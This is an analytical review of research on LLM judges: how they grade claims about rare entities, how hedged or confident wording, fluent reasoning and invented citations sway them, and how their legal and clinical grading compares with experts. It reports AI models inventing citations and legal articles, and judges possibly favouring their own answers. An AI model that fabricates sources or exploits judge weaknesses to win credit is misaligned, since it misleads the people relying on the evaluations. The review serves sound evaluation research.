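*FActScore* (2023), a method that scores long answers claim by claim, comes with human labels for biographies of 183 people. The sample spans four world regions and five bands of frequency, defined as the larger of a person's Wikipedia pageviews and mentions in Wikipedia text. The bands range from under 100 to over 100,000. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the successor to *FActScore*, human annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography and then checked each claim against Wikipedia.

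A researcher could have a current judge grade those claims without access to Wikipedia and calculate its false acceptance rate in each band. This would take little effort and be well worth doing, but the result would be rough. Each band has only about 37 people, and a model that confuses one person with another will get many claims wrong at once. The annotators would also have marked a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't mention it.

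*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) is closer to the reference-free setting because it tests how well methods can check single claims using a model's own knowledge. One of its nine datasets records each entity's Wikipedia pageviews, which makes it possible to measure accuracy by entity popularity. However, Llama 3.1 70B labeled the claims from longer texts, so accuracy on those claims measures agreement with that model rather than with a person.

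Three other benchmarks measure popularity and check their automated graders against people, but their main agreement figures combine common and rare entities. Sun and colleagues report 98% agreement on 840 answers, and Giordano and Razniewski report 80% on 200 statements. *KGHaluBench* reports 79% for the filter that checks whether an answer describes the right entity, and 88% for its check of individual facts. All three also gave their graders reference material, so even a breakdown by popularity would be weak evidence about grading without references.

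### A judge with the answers in its prompt

The nearest current test is ElephantBench, released in August 2026. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its 1,094 questions were built from the kind of web pages that developers' quality filters usually remove from training text. Each question has at least two accepted answers because sources disagree. For example, sources give both 1975 and 1978 as the year Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints. A model earns full credit for giving every accepted answer without adding a wrong one, and partial credit for giving only some of them.

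GPT-5.6-Sol served as the judge. To check it, three graduate students graded answers from four models by the same rules.

| Model that answered | Full credit from humans | Full credit from judge | Difference (points) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 44.46% | 45.84% | +1.38 | 92.8% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.75% | 38.76% | +2.01 | 92.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.40% | 41.86% | +1.46 | 90.1% | 0.82 |
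| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.21% | 36.13% | +0.92 | 93.4% | 0.88 |

The judge and the humans agreed 90% to 93% of the time, but the judge gave all four models full credit more often than the humans did, by 1.44 points on average. The gap was largest for the judge's own answers, which would fit self-preference, though differences this small could be chance. The extra credit may not involve false claims. A judge would also score too high if it treated a vague remark about conflicting dates as covering the second answer.

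These results don't show how the same judge would perform without references. GPT-5.6-Sol had every accepted answer in its prompt and was told not to use outside knowledge. It only had to decide whether two pieces of text meant the same thing, which requires no knowledge of a subject such as Mary Leakey. When it answered the 1,094 questions from memory, it gave all the accepted answers only 45% of the time. Without references, it would therefore often have lacked at least one accepted answer.

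The judge could even err in the other direction and be too strict. If it knew only the 1978 date, it might reject 1975 as a mistake. The test also concerns rare facts more than rare entities, since one of its questions asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth.

### Fluent inventions and a change of judge

NameRank, Li and Shi's main project, measures how many of 36 models recognise each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. Gemini 3 Flash grades each answer using a short reference profile. Li and Shi also tested whether a cheaper measure, embedding similarity, could replace this judge. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists.

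Similarity to the profile could not separate the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. Accepted answers had an average similarity of 0.88, and rejected answers, excluding refusals, averaged 0.80, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The most extreme cases were entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. A false biography of Tollqvist would also resemble a true one, because both would be about nineteenth-century Swedish railways.

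This result suggests a risk for automated graders that reward similarity, such as the first filter in *KGHaluBench*, which combines embedding similarity with a count of shared words. It isn't evidence that LLM judges make the same mistake, because an LLM judge's verdicts exposed the problem here.

NameRank's second check is more relevant to LLM judges. Li and Shi had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 regrade a sample of 538 answers using the same profiles and rules. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted for some groups.

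| Subject of the answer | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 95% | 93% | 77% |
| Computer science faculty | 58% | 62% | 28% |
| Long-tail researchers | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Maths olympiad gold medallists | 12% | 15% | 3% |
| Whole sample | 57% | 58% | 42% |

GPT-5.1 was stricter than Gemini, accepting about four-fifths as many answers about named methods but fewer than half as many about long-tail researchers. The choice of judge therefore made the largest proportional difference to scores for the people whom models knew least about. Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1's strictness as a fairly uniform shift, and it did leave the order of the groups unchanged, but the proportional drop was far from uniform.

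The grading rules may explain part of this. A judge could use its own knowledge to confirm a fact that the profile didn't mention, but had to withhold credit if it couldn't confirm it. Under that rule, g should be close to zero, and a judge that knows less becomes stricter. No humans graded these answers, so the comparison cannot show which judge was right. Gemini over-credited long-tail researchers by 24 points if GPT-5.1 was right, and GPT-5.1 was too harsh by the same amount if Gemini was right.

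### How an average hides the tail

A high overall agreement figure can hide very poor grading of rare subjects. Suppose a developer compares a judge with human graders on 1,000 questions, and they agree on 95% of the 900 questions about common entities but only 60% of the 100 about rare ones. They then agree on 855 + 60 = 915 questions, or 91.5% overall, which is about what ElephantBench found for its judge.

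The overall score can hide the effect on rare entities' scores in the same way. Suppose that all 40 disagreements about rare entities are false acceptances, and that the judge's errors on common entities cancel out. The overall score the judge gives is then only 4 points too high, but its score for rare entities is 40 points too high.

A small random check is unlikely to reveal this. A sample of 200 questions would include only about 20 on rare entities, and 60% agreement on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 21 points. The developer would need to sample rare entities deliberately and report those results separately.

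### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive study would keep the claims as similar as possible and vary only how often the entity appears in training text. Every claim could have the same form, such as "Anders Tollqvist was born in Växjö", with no wording that expresses confidence or doubt. The judge would separately grade one true and one false claim about each entity. Half the claims in every frequency band would then be true, so kappa would be comparable across bands. The false birthplace should be in the same country as the real one and about as well known, because a famous place name might influence the judge.

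The researchers should count how often each entity appears in a published training text, such as that of the OLMo models, because pageviews are a poor guide among the rarest entities. These counts would only be approximate for models with private training data. The sample should also include people with no Wikipedia article, whose details the researchers could take from archives and local newspapers.

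In separate sessions, each judge would answer the question from memory, grade the claim without a reference, and grade it again with one. If false acceptances rose with rarity only when the judge had no reference, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. The answers from memory would show how often a judge can recognise a fact it cannot recall.

Human graders would need a search engine and plenty of time. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators could settle 439 of 661 claims using evidence that a program had collected, but they had to search manually for the other 222. Of those, 125 were true claims about little-known matters, and graders in a hurry might have marked many of them unsupported. Graders should therefore be able to answer "no evidence found", and the researchers should use the records they collected beforehand to score both people and LLM judges. A second group of people,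 grading without search, would show whether LLM judges are more credulous than equally uninformed people.

The study would be large but feasible. Reliably distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 false claims in each band. Five bands, with an equal number of true claims, would need about 2,900 claims in total. If one person grades each claim and spends ten minutes searching, the grading would take roughly 480 hours.

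If judges over-credit claims about rare entities, their false acceptance rate should rise faster with rarity than the rate for people who can search. If their false rejection rate rose instead, rarity would be making judges too strict, and developers would be underrating models that know obscure facts.

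## Do judges reward confident wording?

The false biography of Anders Tollqvist is convincing because it reads smoothly, gives exact places and dates, and never hints at doubt. A writer can change each of these qualities separately, and each affects judges differently, although people often call them all "confident wording".

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | Tollqvist was born in Växjö in 1841. |
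| Less fluent | Tollqvist, born he was Växjö, year 1841. |
| Less specific | Tollqvist was born in southern Sweden in the nineteenth century. |
| With declared certainty | I am certain that Tollqvist was born in Växjö in 1841. |
| With declared doubt | I'm not sure, but Tollqvist was born in Växjö in 1841. |

Phrases such as "I am certain" are strengtheners, and phrases such as "I'm not sure" are weakeners. Neither changes the claim about Tollqvist. Adding detail does, because the year can be wrong even when the century is right. Like most model output, the plain sentence expresses neither certainty nor doubt.

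### Declared certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies only the phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) or uncertainty (weakeners). Its question-answering part has 2,000 items, each with a factual question, a reference answer, and an answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote every answer twice, once with a strengthener and once with a weakener, chosen from the 20 of each that models use most. Five judges then saw the question, the reference and one version of the answer, and replied yes or no to whether the answer was correct.

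The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthener | Right, weakener | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthener | Wrong, weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
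| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Plain answers usually did best, answers with strengtheners came next, and answers with weakeners did worst. Declaring certainty didn't make any of these judges more likely to accept a wrong answer, and it made four of them less likely to. Expressing doubt lowered acceptance far more. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of right answers in plain wording but only 73.7% of the same answers with a weakener.

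The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with such phrases, but its main results table seems to have swapped that judge's figures for right and wrong answers. The figures above combine the paper's separate results for its two sources of questions, and in them GPT-4 Turbo follows the usual order.

Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since a judge could read the weakeners "seems unlikely", "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" as denials or refusals. These three make up 21% of the weakeners, enough in principle to explain GPT-4o's 19-point drop. But the same mix of phrases lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of Bing's right answers by only 6.6 points, so the penalty also depends on the rest of the answer.

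The second part of EMBER is a pairwise test with 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect output and no reference answer. When both outputs were plain, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. That fell to 88.3% when only the correct output had a weakener, and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama-3 8B, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. Strengtheners again did not make GPT-4o favor an output. When the correct output had a weakener, GPT-4o chose it slightly more often against an incorrect output with a strengthener (90.3%) than against a plain one (88.3%).

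This part is closer to reference-free grading, but it includes tasks such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, which hardly test rare knowledge.

The penalty was large enough to reverse a ranking of models. Llama-3 70B preferred GPT-4o's outputs to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time once GPT-4o's outputs contained weakeners. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to leave out weakeners even when it is uncertain.

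The researchers also tried two changes to Llama-3 70B's prompt: a warning that these phrases may be deceptive, and an instruction to reason about the answer. Both helped in the pairwise test, where a weakener on the correct output originally lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. But on GPT-4's right answers to factual questions, the drop grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. The researchers' conclusion that both changes made the judge more robust is therefore only partly right.

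### Do people ignore tone?

EMBER also tested nine proficient English speakers, who graded 100 question-answering items. They worked in three groups of three, and each group saw one version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% with plain wording, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. On the full set of 2,000 items, GPT-4o's accuracy by the same measure fell from 89.6% with plain wording to 79.7% with weakeners. A test of 100 items could easily miss a drop of two or three points, but probably not a ten-point drop.

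The human graders had the reference answer and were told not to search. They compared two pieces of text, and tone has little bearing on whether both name the same person. The LLM judges also had the reference, so the comparison between the two groups is fair. But it can't show how people grade a claim about Tollqvist without a reference, and it covers only English.

People are much more susceptible to confident wording when checking takes effort. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers themselves carefully checked about 60 of the answers in each tone.

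The crowd workers reported factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers, and the researchers in 12.5%. For the assertive answers, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. So the assertive answers contained more errors, yet the crowd workers reported fewer. Their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, which didn't encourage long searches.

The hidden instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. This makes the experiment a less clean test of wording than EMBER. The researchers who designed the experiment also did the careful checking. No one appears to have repeated it directly with newer models, though later studies of how people rely on AI answers suggest a similar conclusion.

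Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used 60 very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Bilingual participants saw only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied heavily on confident openings in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. But people rely most on plain answers, less on answers with strengtheners and least on hedged ones, the same order as for EMBER's judges. The effect of hedging also varies by language. For example, the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation.

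When questions are hard enough, people may accept wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer without explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. The researchers chose the questions because most people in a pilot study got them wrong, and they warn that the result probably reflects that choice.

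People with a reference ignored expressions of doubt, while LLM judges did not. But people without a reference are also swayed by tone, and none of these studies compares judges with people who also lack a reference.

### Tone and newer judges

Current judges seem to handle an explicit contrast in tone fairly well when they know the subject. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions, which cover common misconceptions. In each pair, the wrong answer sounded confident and the right one uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The study didn't include the same pairs without the difference in tone, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors tone caused, but for Claude the effect can't have been large.

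Other tests still find an effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one candidate more assertive shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.04 to 0.11 under ordinary judging. This doesn't necessarily conflict with EMBER, where strengtheners (expressions of certainty) slightly lowered acceptance, because an answer can become more assertive by dropping its qualifications without declaring that it is certain.

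Judges may also mistake tentative wording for a lack of detail. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested judges on job-interview answers. One candidate, asked how they handle feedback from teammates, said they try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow. Llama-3.1 8B scored this answer 1, citing a lack of detail. The paper attributes such scores to the tentative "I try to", but the answer does lack detail, so the example doesn't show which caused the score.

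### Fluent reasoning

A wrong answer can be more persuasive when a fluent argument comes with it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges grade answers without a reference answer, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning that led to it. The table covers 500 questions that people had typed into Google. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% were right.

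| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

In the two-number model, g is a judge's chance of accepting an answer it can't check. The reasoning raised g from 0.76 to 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.15 for Claude. Claude became much stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since its k fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Its overall agreement with the answer key still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong.

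When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

Reasoning contains facts and arguments as well as fluent prose, so the researchers also tried to isolate fluency. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the statements at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong, fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. With the statements at the end, the rates fell less, to 86.0% for Qwen3-8B and 39.2% for GPT-4o.

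The inserted remark about the Earth's orbit didn't change any of the evidence for the answer, so coherence clearly matters to these judges. But a sudden irrelevant remark is also a fair reason to suspect that something went wrong when the model generated the answer. The result shows that judges accept incoherent answers less often, but not that they accept polished prose in place of evidence.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied the explanation added to them. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as text written to persuade, so an answer can gain undeserved credit even when its author isn't trying to manipulate the judge.

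### Specific detail

Detail can help or hurt a wrong answer, depending on whether the judge can check it. *BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for judges' biases, found that a Qwen3-8B judge tends to favour elaborate answers even when the extra detail adds no accuracy. In *Beyond Case Law*, by contrast, GPT-4o graded with a reference, and most of its wrongful rejections were of answers that gave more detail than a short reference. A judge cannot credit such detail if it treats the reference as complete. GPT-4o also often accepted generic answers that people marked down for leaving out a necessary name, such as that of a ministry.

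*C2-Faith* (2026) shows how detail can expose an error. Researchers altered steps in chains of reasoning and asked o4-mini whether each step followed. The altered steps it accepted contained more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught contained more fractions, roots and equations. A judge can check a concrete mathematical expression by calculating, but it can't check the year 1841 that way, so for Tollqvist the detail may add plausibility without making an error any easier to detect.

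### Invented citations

An invented citation may do more harm than a confident tone because it looks like support. Yin and colleagues tested this with the same kind of pairs, but the wrong answer now contained invented citations, named institutions and scholarly jargon, while the right answer had no embellishment. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance.

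Ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts, it typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. A warning about fake authority, given before grading, corrected 62 of the 106 and raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6%. Such a warning is worth adding to a judge's prompt, though Gemma still chose the wrong answer a quarter of the time even when warned.

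Citations don't always raise an answer's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references on the general topic to models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't rise. A judge may find a reading list at the end of an answer less persuasive than an invented study that appears to confirm the exact claim.

Citations can also count against a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points in three models and raised them by up to 4.6 points in three others. On true claims, they raised errors by 3 to 22 points in all seven. The models were responding to prompts, not grading answers, so the figures don't apply directly to judges. But they suggest that an invented citation can lead a model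 to reject a true claim as well as to accept a false one.

Asking a judge to check whether a source exists only partly works. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models with online search to classify 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 88% of the valid ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a purpose-built system that paired a judge with a structured verifier did better, catching 78% of the fabrications that people had identified. Its typical mistake was to call a real citation fake.

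People seldom check citations either. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random from other people's questions, though relevant citations raised it more. Participants checked citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. A person who follows up the source for Tollqvist's bridge is therefore a better grader than one who only sees that a source exists.

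### Does wording matter more for rare subjects?

No published study appears to have varied the wording of a claim and the rarity of its subject together. The idea that judges rely on fluency instead of supporting evidence when they grade claims about little-known subjects is therefore still an inference.

The closest test of this question varied how famous the names were, but not how confidently the claims were worded. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions whose options ranged from obscure to famous names. When the correct choice was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. They were about equally confident whether they chose a famous name or an obscure one. If judges have the same tendency, they might accept a false claim that a famous engineer designed the Hällby bridge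 more readily than a false claim that the little-known Tollqvist did.

Under the two-number model, wording should matter more for rare subjects. Suppose a weakener lowers g from 0.8 to 0.5. In the earlier worked example, false acceptance would fall from 8% to 5% for the famous subject and from 64% to 40% for the obscure one. The drop is eight times as large for the obscure subject because the judge relies on wording eight times as often.

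But in the model, wording has no effect when the judge has the fact, and the evidence contradicts this. EMBER's question-answering judges had the reference in their prompts and still rejected right answers that expressed doubt. Claude chose answers with invented citations even though it could tell that the claims were false. Those errors look more like a preference for a certain style than a way to make up for missing knowledge, and such a preference could be just as strong for well-known subjects like Paris as for little-known ones like Växjö.

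Researchers could separate these explanations by extending the experiment on rare entities. They could present each of its roughly 2,900 claims in four versions: plain, with a strengthener, with a weakener and with an invented citation. Each judge would have to give about 11,600 verdicts, but the claims would need no new fact-checking. Human graders would each see only one version of a claim. If the gap in false acceptances between plain and hedged wording widens as entities become rarer, judges are probably relying on tone when they lack knowledge. If the gap stays the same, they probably penalize hedging whether or not they know the subject.

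## Do judges grade specialist answers more generously than experts do?

Studies conflict on whether LLM judges grade specialist answers more generously than experts do. GPT-4o scored Polish legal writing far too high but answers about Korean fire-safety law too low. The available studies are small because testing a judge on specialist work takes specialists, whose time is expensive. Such work requires a grader to apply knowledge as well as recall it, so a judge can recall every fact in a piece of dietary advice and still miss that a dietitian would call it dangerous.

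### Dietitians and psychologists

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. They wrote 25 prompts for each field, on subjects such as food allergies and anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. The experts chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs without a reference answer. The researchers later repeated the exercise with ten lay people per field.

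| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time, so the judge's agreement rates of 64% and 60% are not far above chance. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised agreement very little. The gain was a single prompt in each field if the researchers counted one expert verdict per prompt, as their round percentages suggest.

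The judge, GPT-4, agreed with lay people more often than the experts agreed with one another. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. It could also be that GPT-4 and the lay people lacked the same knowledge and so relied on the same visible qualities, such as the amount of detail.

Lower agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge is generous, because a judge that picks the wrong answer in a pairwise comparison overrates that answer and underrates the other. The graders' reasons are more informative. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that the judge often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind, and that its reasons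 tended to repeat details from the prompt or the answers. It also treated longer explanations as clearer, while the experts often preferred short ones that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

A judge that overlooks harmful advice when comparing two answers would presumably also score that advice too high when grading one answer alone. But GPT-4's failure to mention the winner's faults is weak evidence that it missed them. It was asked only after its verdict why it had chosen the winner, so it could have noticed faults and left them out of its two- or three-sentence reply.

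The judge agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time about which answer was more accurate, but with the dietitians only 56% of the time. The researchers point to conflicting and fast-changing dietary advice, which would make the judge's own knowledge less reliable. That explanation may be right, but each figure is based on only about ten comparisons.

### A Polish exam

A study that uses absolute scores can measure generosity directly. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a case that the researchers hadn't seen beforehand. The exam's official committee marked the drafts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o marked the same drafts using a prompt that contained the marking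 criteria and a list of correct answers.

| Author of the draft | Total: committee | Total: judge | Use of law (max. 30): committee | Use of law: judge | Facts (max. 30): committee | Facts: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

The judge gave the drafts 51, 60 and 77 points more than the committee did. Of those 188 points, 146 were for the use of law and the analysis of facts. On style and language, worth ten points, the judge gave GPT-4.1 and Claude only one point more than the committee did, and Bielik, a small Polish model, five more. The judge's scores differed by only five points between the best and worst drafts, compared with 29 for the committee.

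The committee found that the models cited articles that don't exist or don't apply, and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The committee would have disqualified all three models. Its members admitted that the fluent drafts had looked legally sound at first glance, but they knew enough law to find the errors when they read more closely.

The judge's answer list helps explain how it could grade so badly with a reference in its prompt. The list gave the right conclusion on points such as the filing deadline and the fee, but it could not include every article that a model might invent. GPT-4o would have needed knowledge of Polish procurement law to detect that Article 514(4) was fictitious. For anything the reference doesn't mention, the judge is in effect grading without a reference. But this doesn't explain all of the error. Bielik did little more than repeat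 provisions already quoted in the case description. GPT-4o could have detected this by comparing the draft with its list, yet it still awarded 28 points out of 30.

Three drafts and one judge are very little evidence. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, because the law on exam secrecy ruled out a blind test. Its members said that this hadn't affected their marks, but people are poor judges of their own bias. Even if bias accounted for half of each gap, GPT-4o would still have marked every draft more than 25 points too high.

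### An answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

The Polish comparison treats the committee's mark as the true one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be risky. Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 LLM judges independently marked the same 15 exam answers out of 10. All of them had the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

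One question concerned a company's liability to outsiders who deal in good faith with its directors. A candidate correctly concluded that the company owed a supplier the price of some refrigerators. In the model answer, this conclusion rests on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects outsiders who act in good faith. The candidate discussed good faith but cited only Section 1023, which states the general rule, and Section 66, which covers a company's purposes.

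The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6. All the graders noticed that the answer left out the decisive section, and the three LLM judges named that section in their reasons, but the graders disagreed about how much the omission mattered. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The rules don't specify which range applies when the reasoning is sound but omits the decisive section.

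Whether the judges over-credited this answer therefore depends on which examiner is right.

| Human standard | Score | LLM judges' average (5.7), by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest examiner | 1 | 4.7 points too high |
| Average of the three | 5.3 | 0.3 points too high |
| Middle score | 7 | 1.3 points too low |
| Most generous examiner | 8 | 2.3 points too low |

If only the strictest examiner had marked this answer, it would look like a serious case of an LLM judge over-crediting flawed legal reasoning because the conclusion was right. If either of the other two had been the only examiner, the LLM judges would look harsh. The average of 5.3 doesn't represent the examiners' views well, since none of them gave a score near it.

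Over all 15 answers, these three judges averaged 6.1 and the examiners 5.8. The difference is small partly because errors in both directions cancel out. A stricter test counts a score as too generous only if it is higher than every examiner's score for the same answer. Five of the judges' 45 scores were too generous by this test, and eight were lower than every examiner's. Three of the five high scores went to a single answer, which the examiners marked 5, 6 and 6 and the judges marked 7.5, 8 and 9. This answer is a much better example of over-crediting than the refrigerator answer, because the examiners' marks were close together.

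Some of the other judges were more lenient. Three answers, including the one about refrigerators, omitted Section 1023/1 and split the examiners in the same way. The most generous examiner gave these answers an average of 7.2, and four of the 26 LLM judges gave them a higher average. One of the four, GPT-5.4 Mini, identified the reasoning as wrong or incomplete but still placed the answer in the "good" band because the conclusion was correct.

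Akarajaradwong and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, on these three answers, 22 of the 26 judges scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. "Near" covers any average of 5 or more, so it includes judges whose scores fell between those of the lenient and strict examiners. But the researchers rightly warn about developers choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel's average. If two of the three panel members are lenient, this method will reject a judge that follows the strict reading, even if that reading is legally defensible.

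### How much do experts disagree?

The Thai examiners agreed well on the ten answers to two of the questions, with a score of 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several graders and numerical scores. On the five answers to the third question, about directors, alpha was −0.34, which is worse than chance. The researchers deliberately didn't have the examiners discuss sample answers beforehand, because benchmarks often rely on marks from experts who haven't done so either.

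Legal examiners also differ widely outside Thailand. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test built from German public-law cases, cites research in which many markers graded the same law exam answers. The harshest and most generous marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. With only one marker per answer, an LLM judge could look several points too generous or too harsh because of who that marker was.

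Disagreement between markers doesn't explain the Polish judge's results. Its smallest gap was 51 points out of 100, while the two most extreme German markers differed by about 36% of the scale. But this disagreement does make a gap of a few points between an LLM judge and a single expert hardly worth reporting.

### A judge stricter than people

In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge was stricter than the human graders. The questions came from a public petition portal where people ask South Korea's National Fire Agency how the rules apply to their buildings, for instance whether an open-air corridor counts towards a floor's area. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also judged them, using the agency's official replies as references. As the earlier table of its verdicts showed, 10.8% of all answers were ones it rejected but the human graders accepted, and only 0.9% were ones it accepted but they rejected.

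GPT-4o graded even its own answers strictly, so any preference for them was weak here. In a separate pairwise test, it chose its own answer over the agency's only 17.5% of the time, even when it had been given the relevant law before answering.

The judge's instructions probably contributed. The judge had to reply "1" if the answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the official one, and "0" otherwise, with no explanation. An accurate but brief answer could not get partial credit.

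GPT-4o was a strict judge compared with the two human graders, who were careful readers but had no special legal training. They might have accepted vague wording that a fire-safety lawyer would reject. Any apparent false rejection by GPT-4o that the lawyer agreed with would then count as correct, so a specialist might have found GPT-4o less strict.

### Newer judges and faulty answer keys

A newer model can grade more generously than an older one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that on the 12 Thai answers that didn't depend on the missing section, GPT-5.4 Pro gave an average score of 6.25 out of 10, the same as the most generous examiner, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave 7.4. The examiners mostly agreed with one another on these answers, so inconsistent human grading is unlikely to explain the newer model's higher scores.

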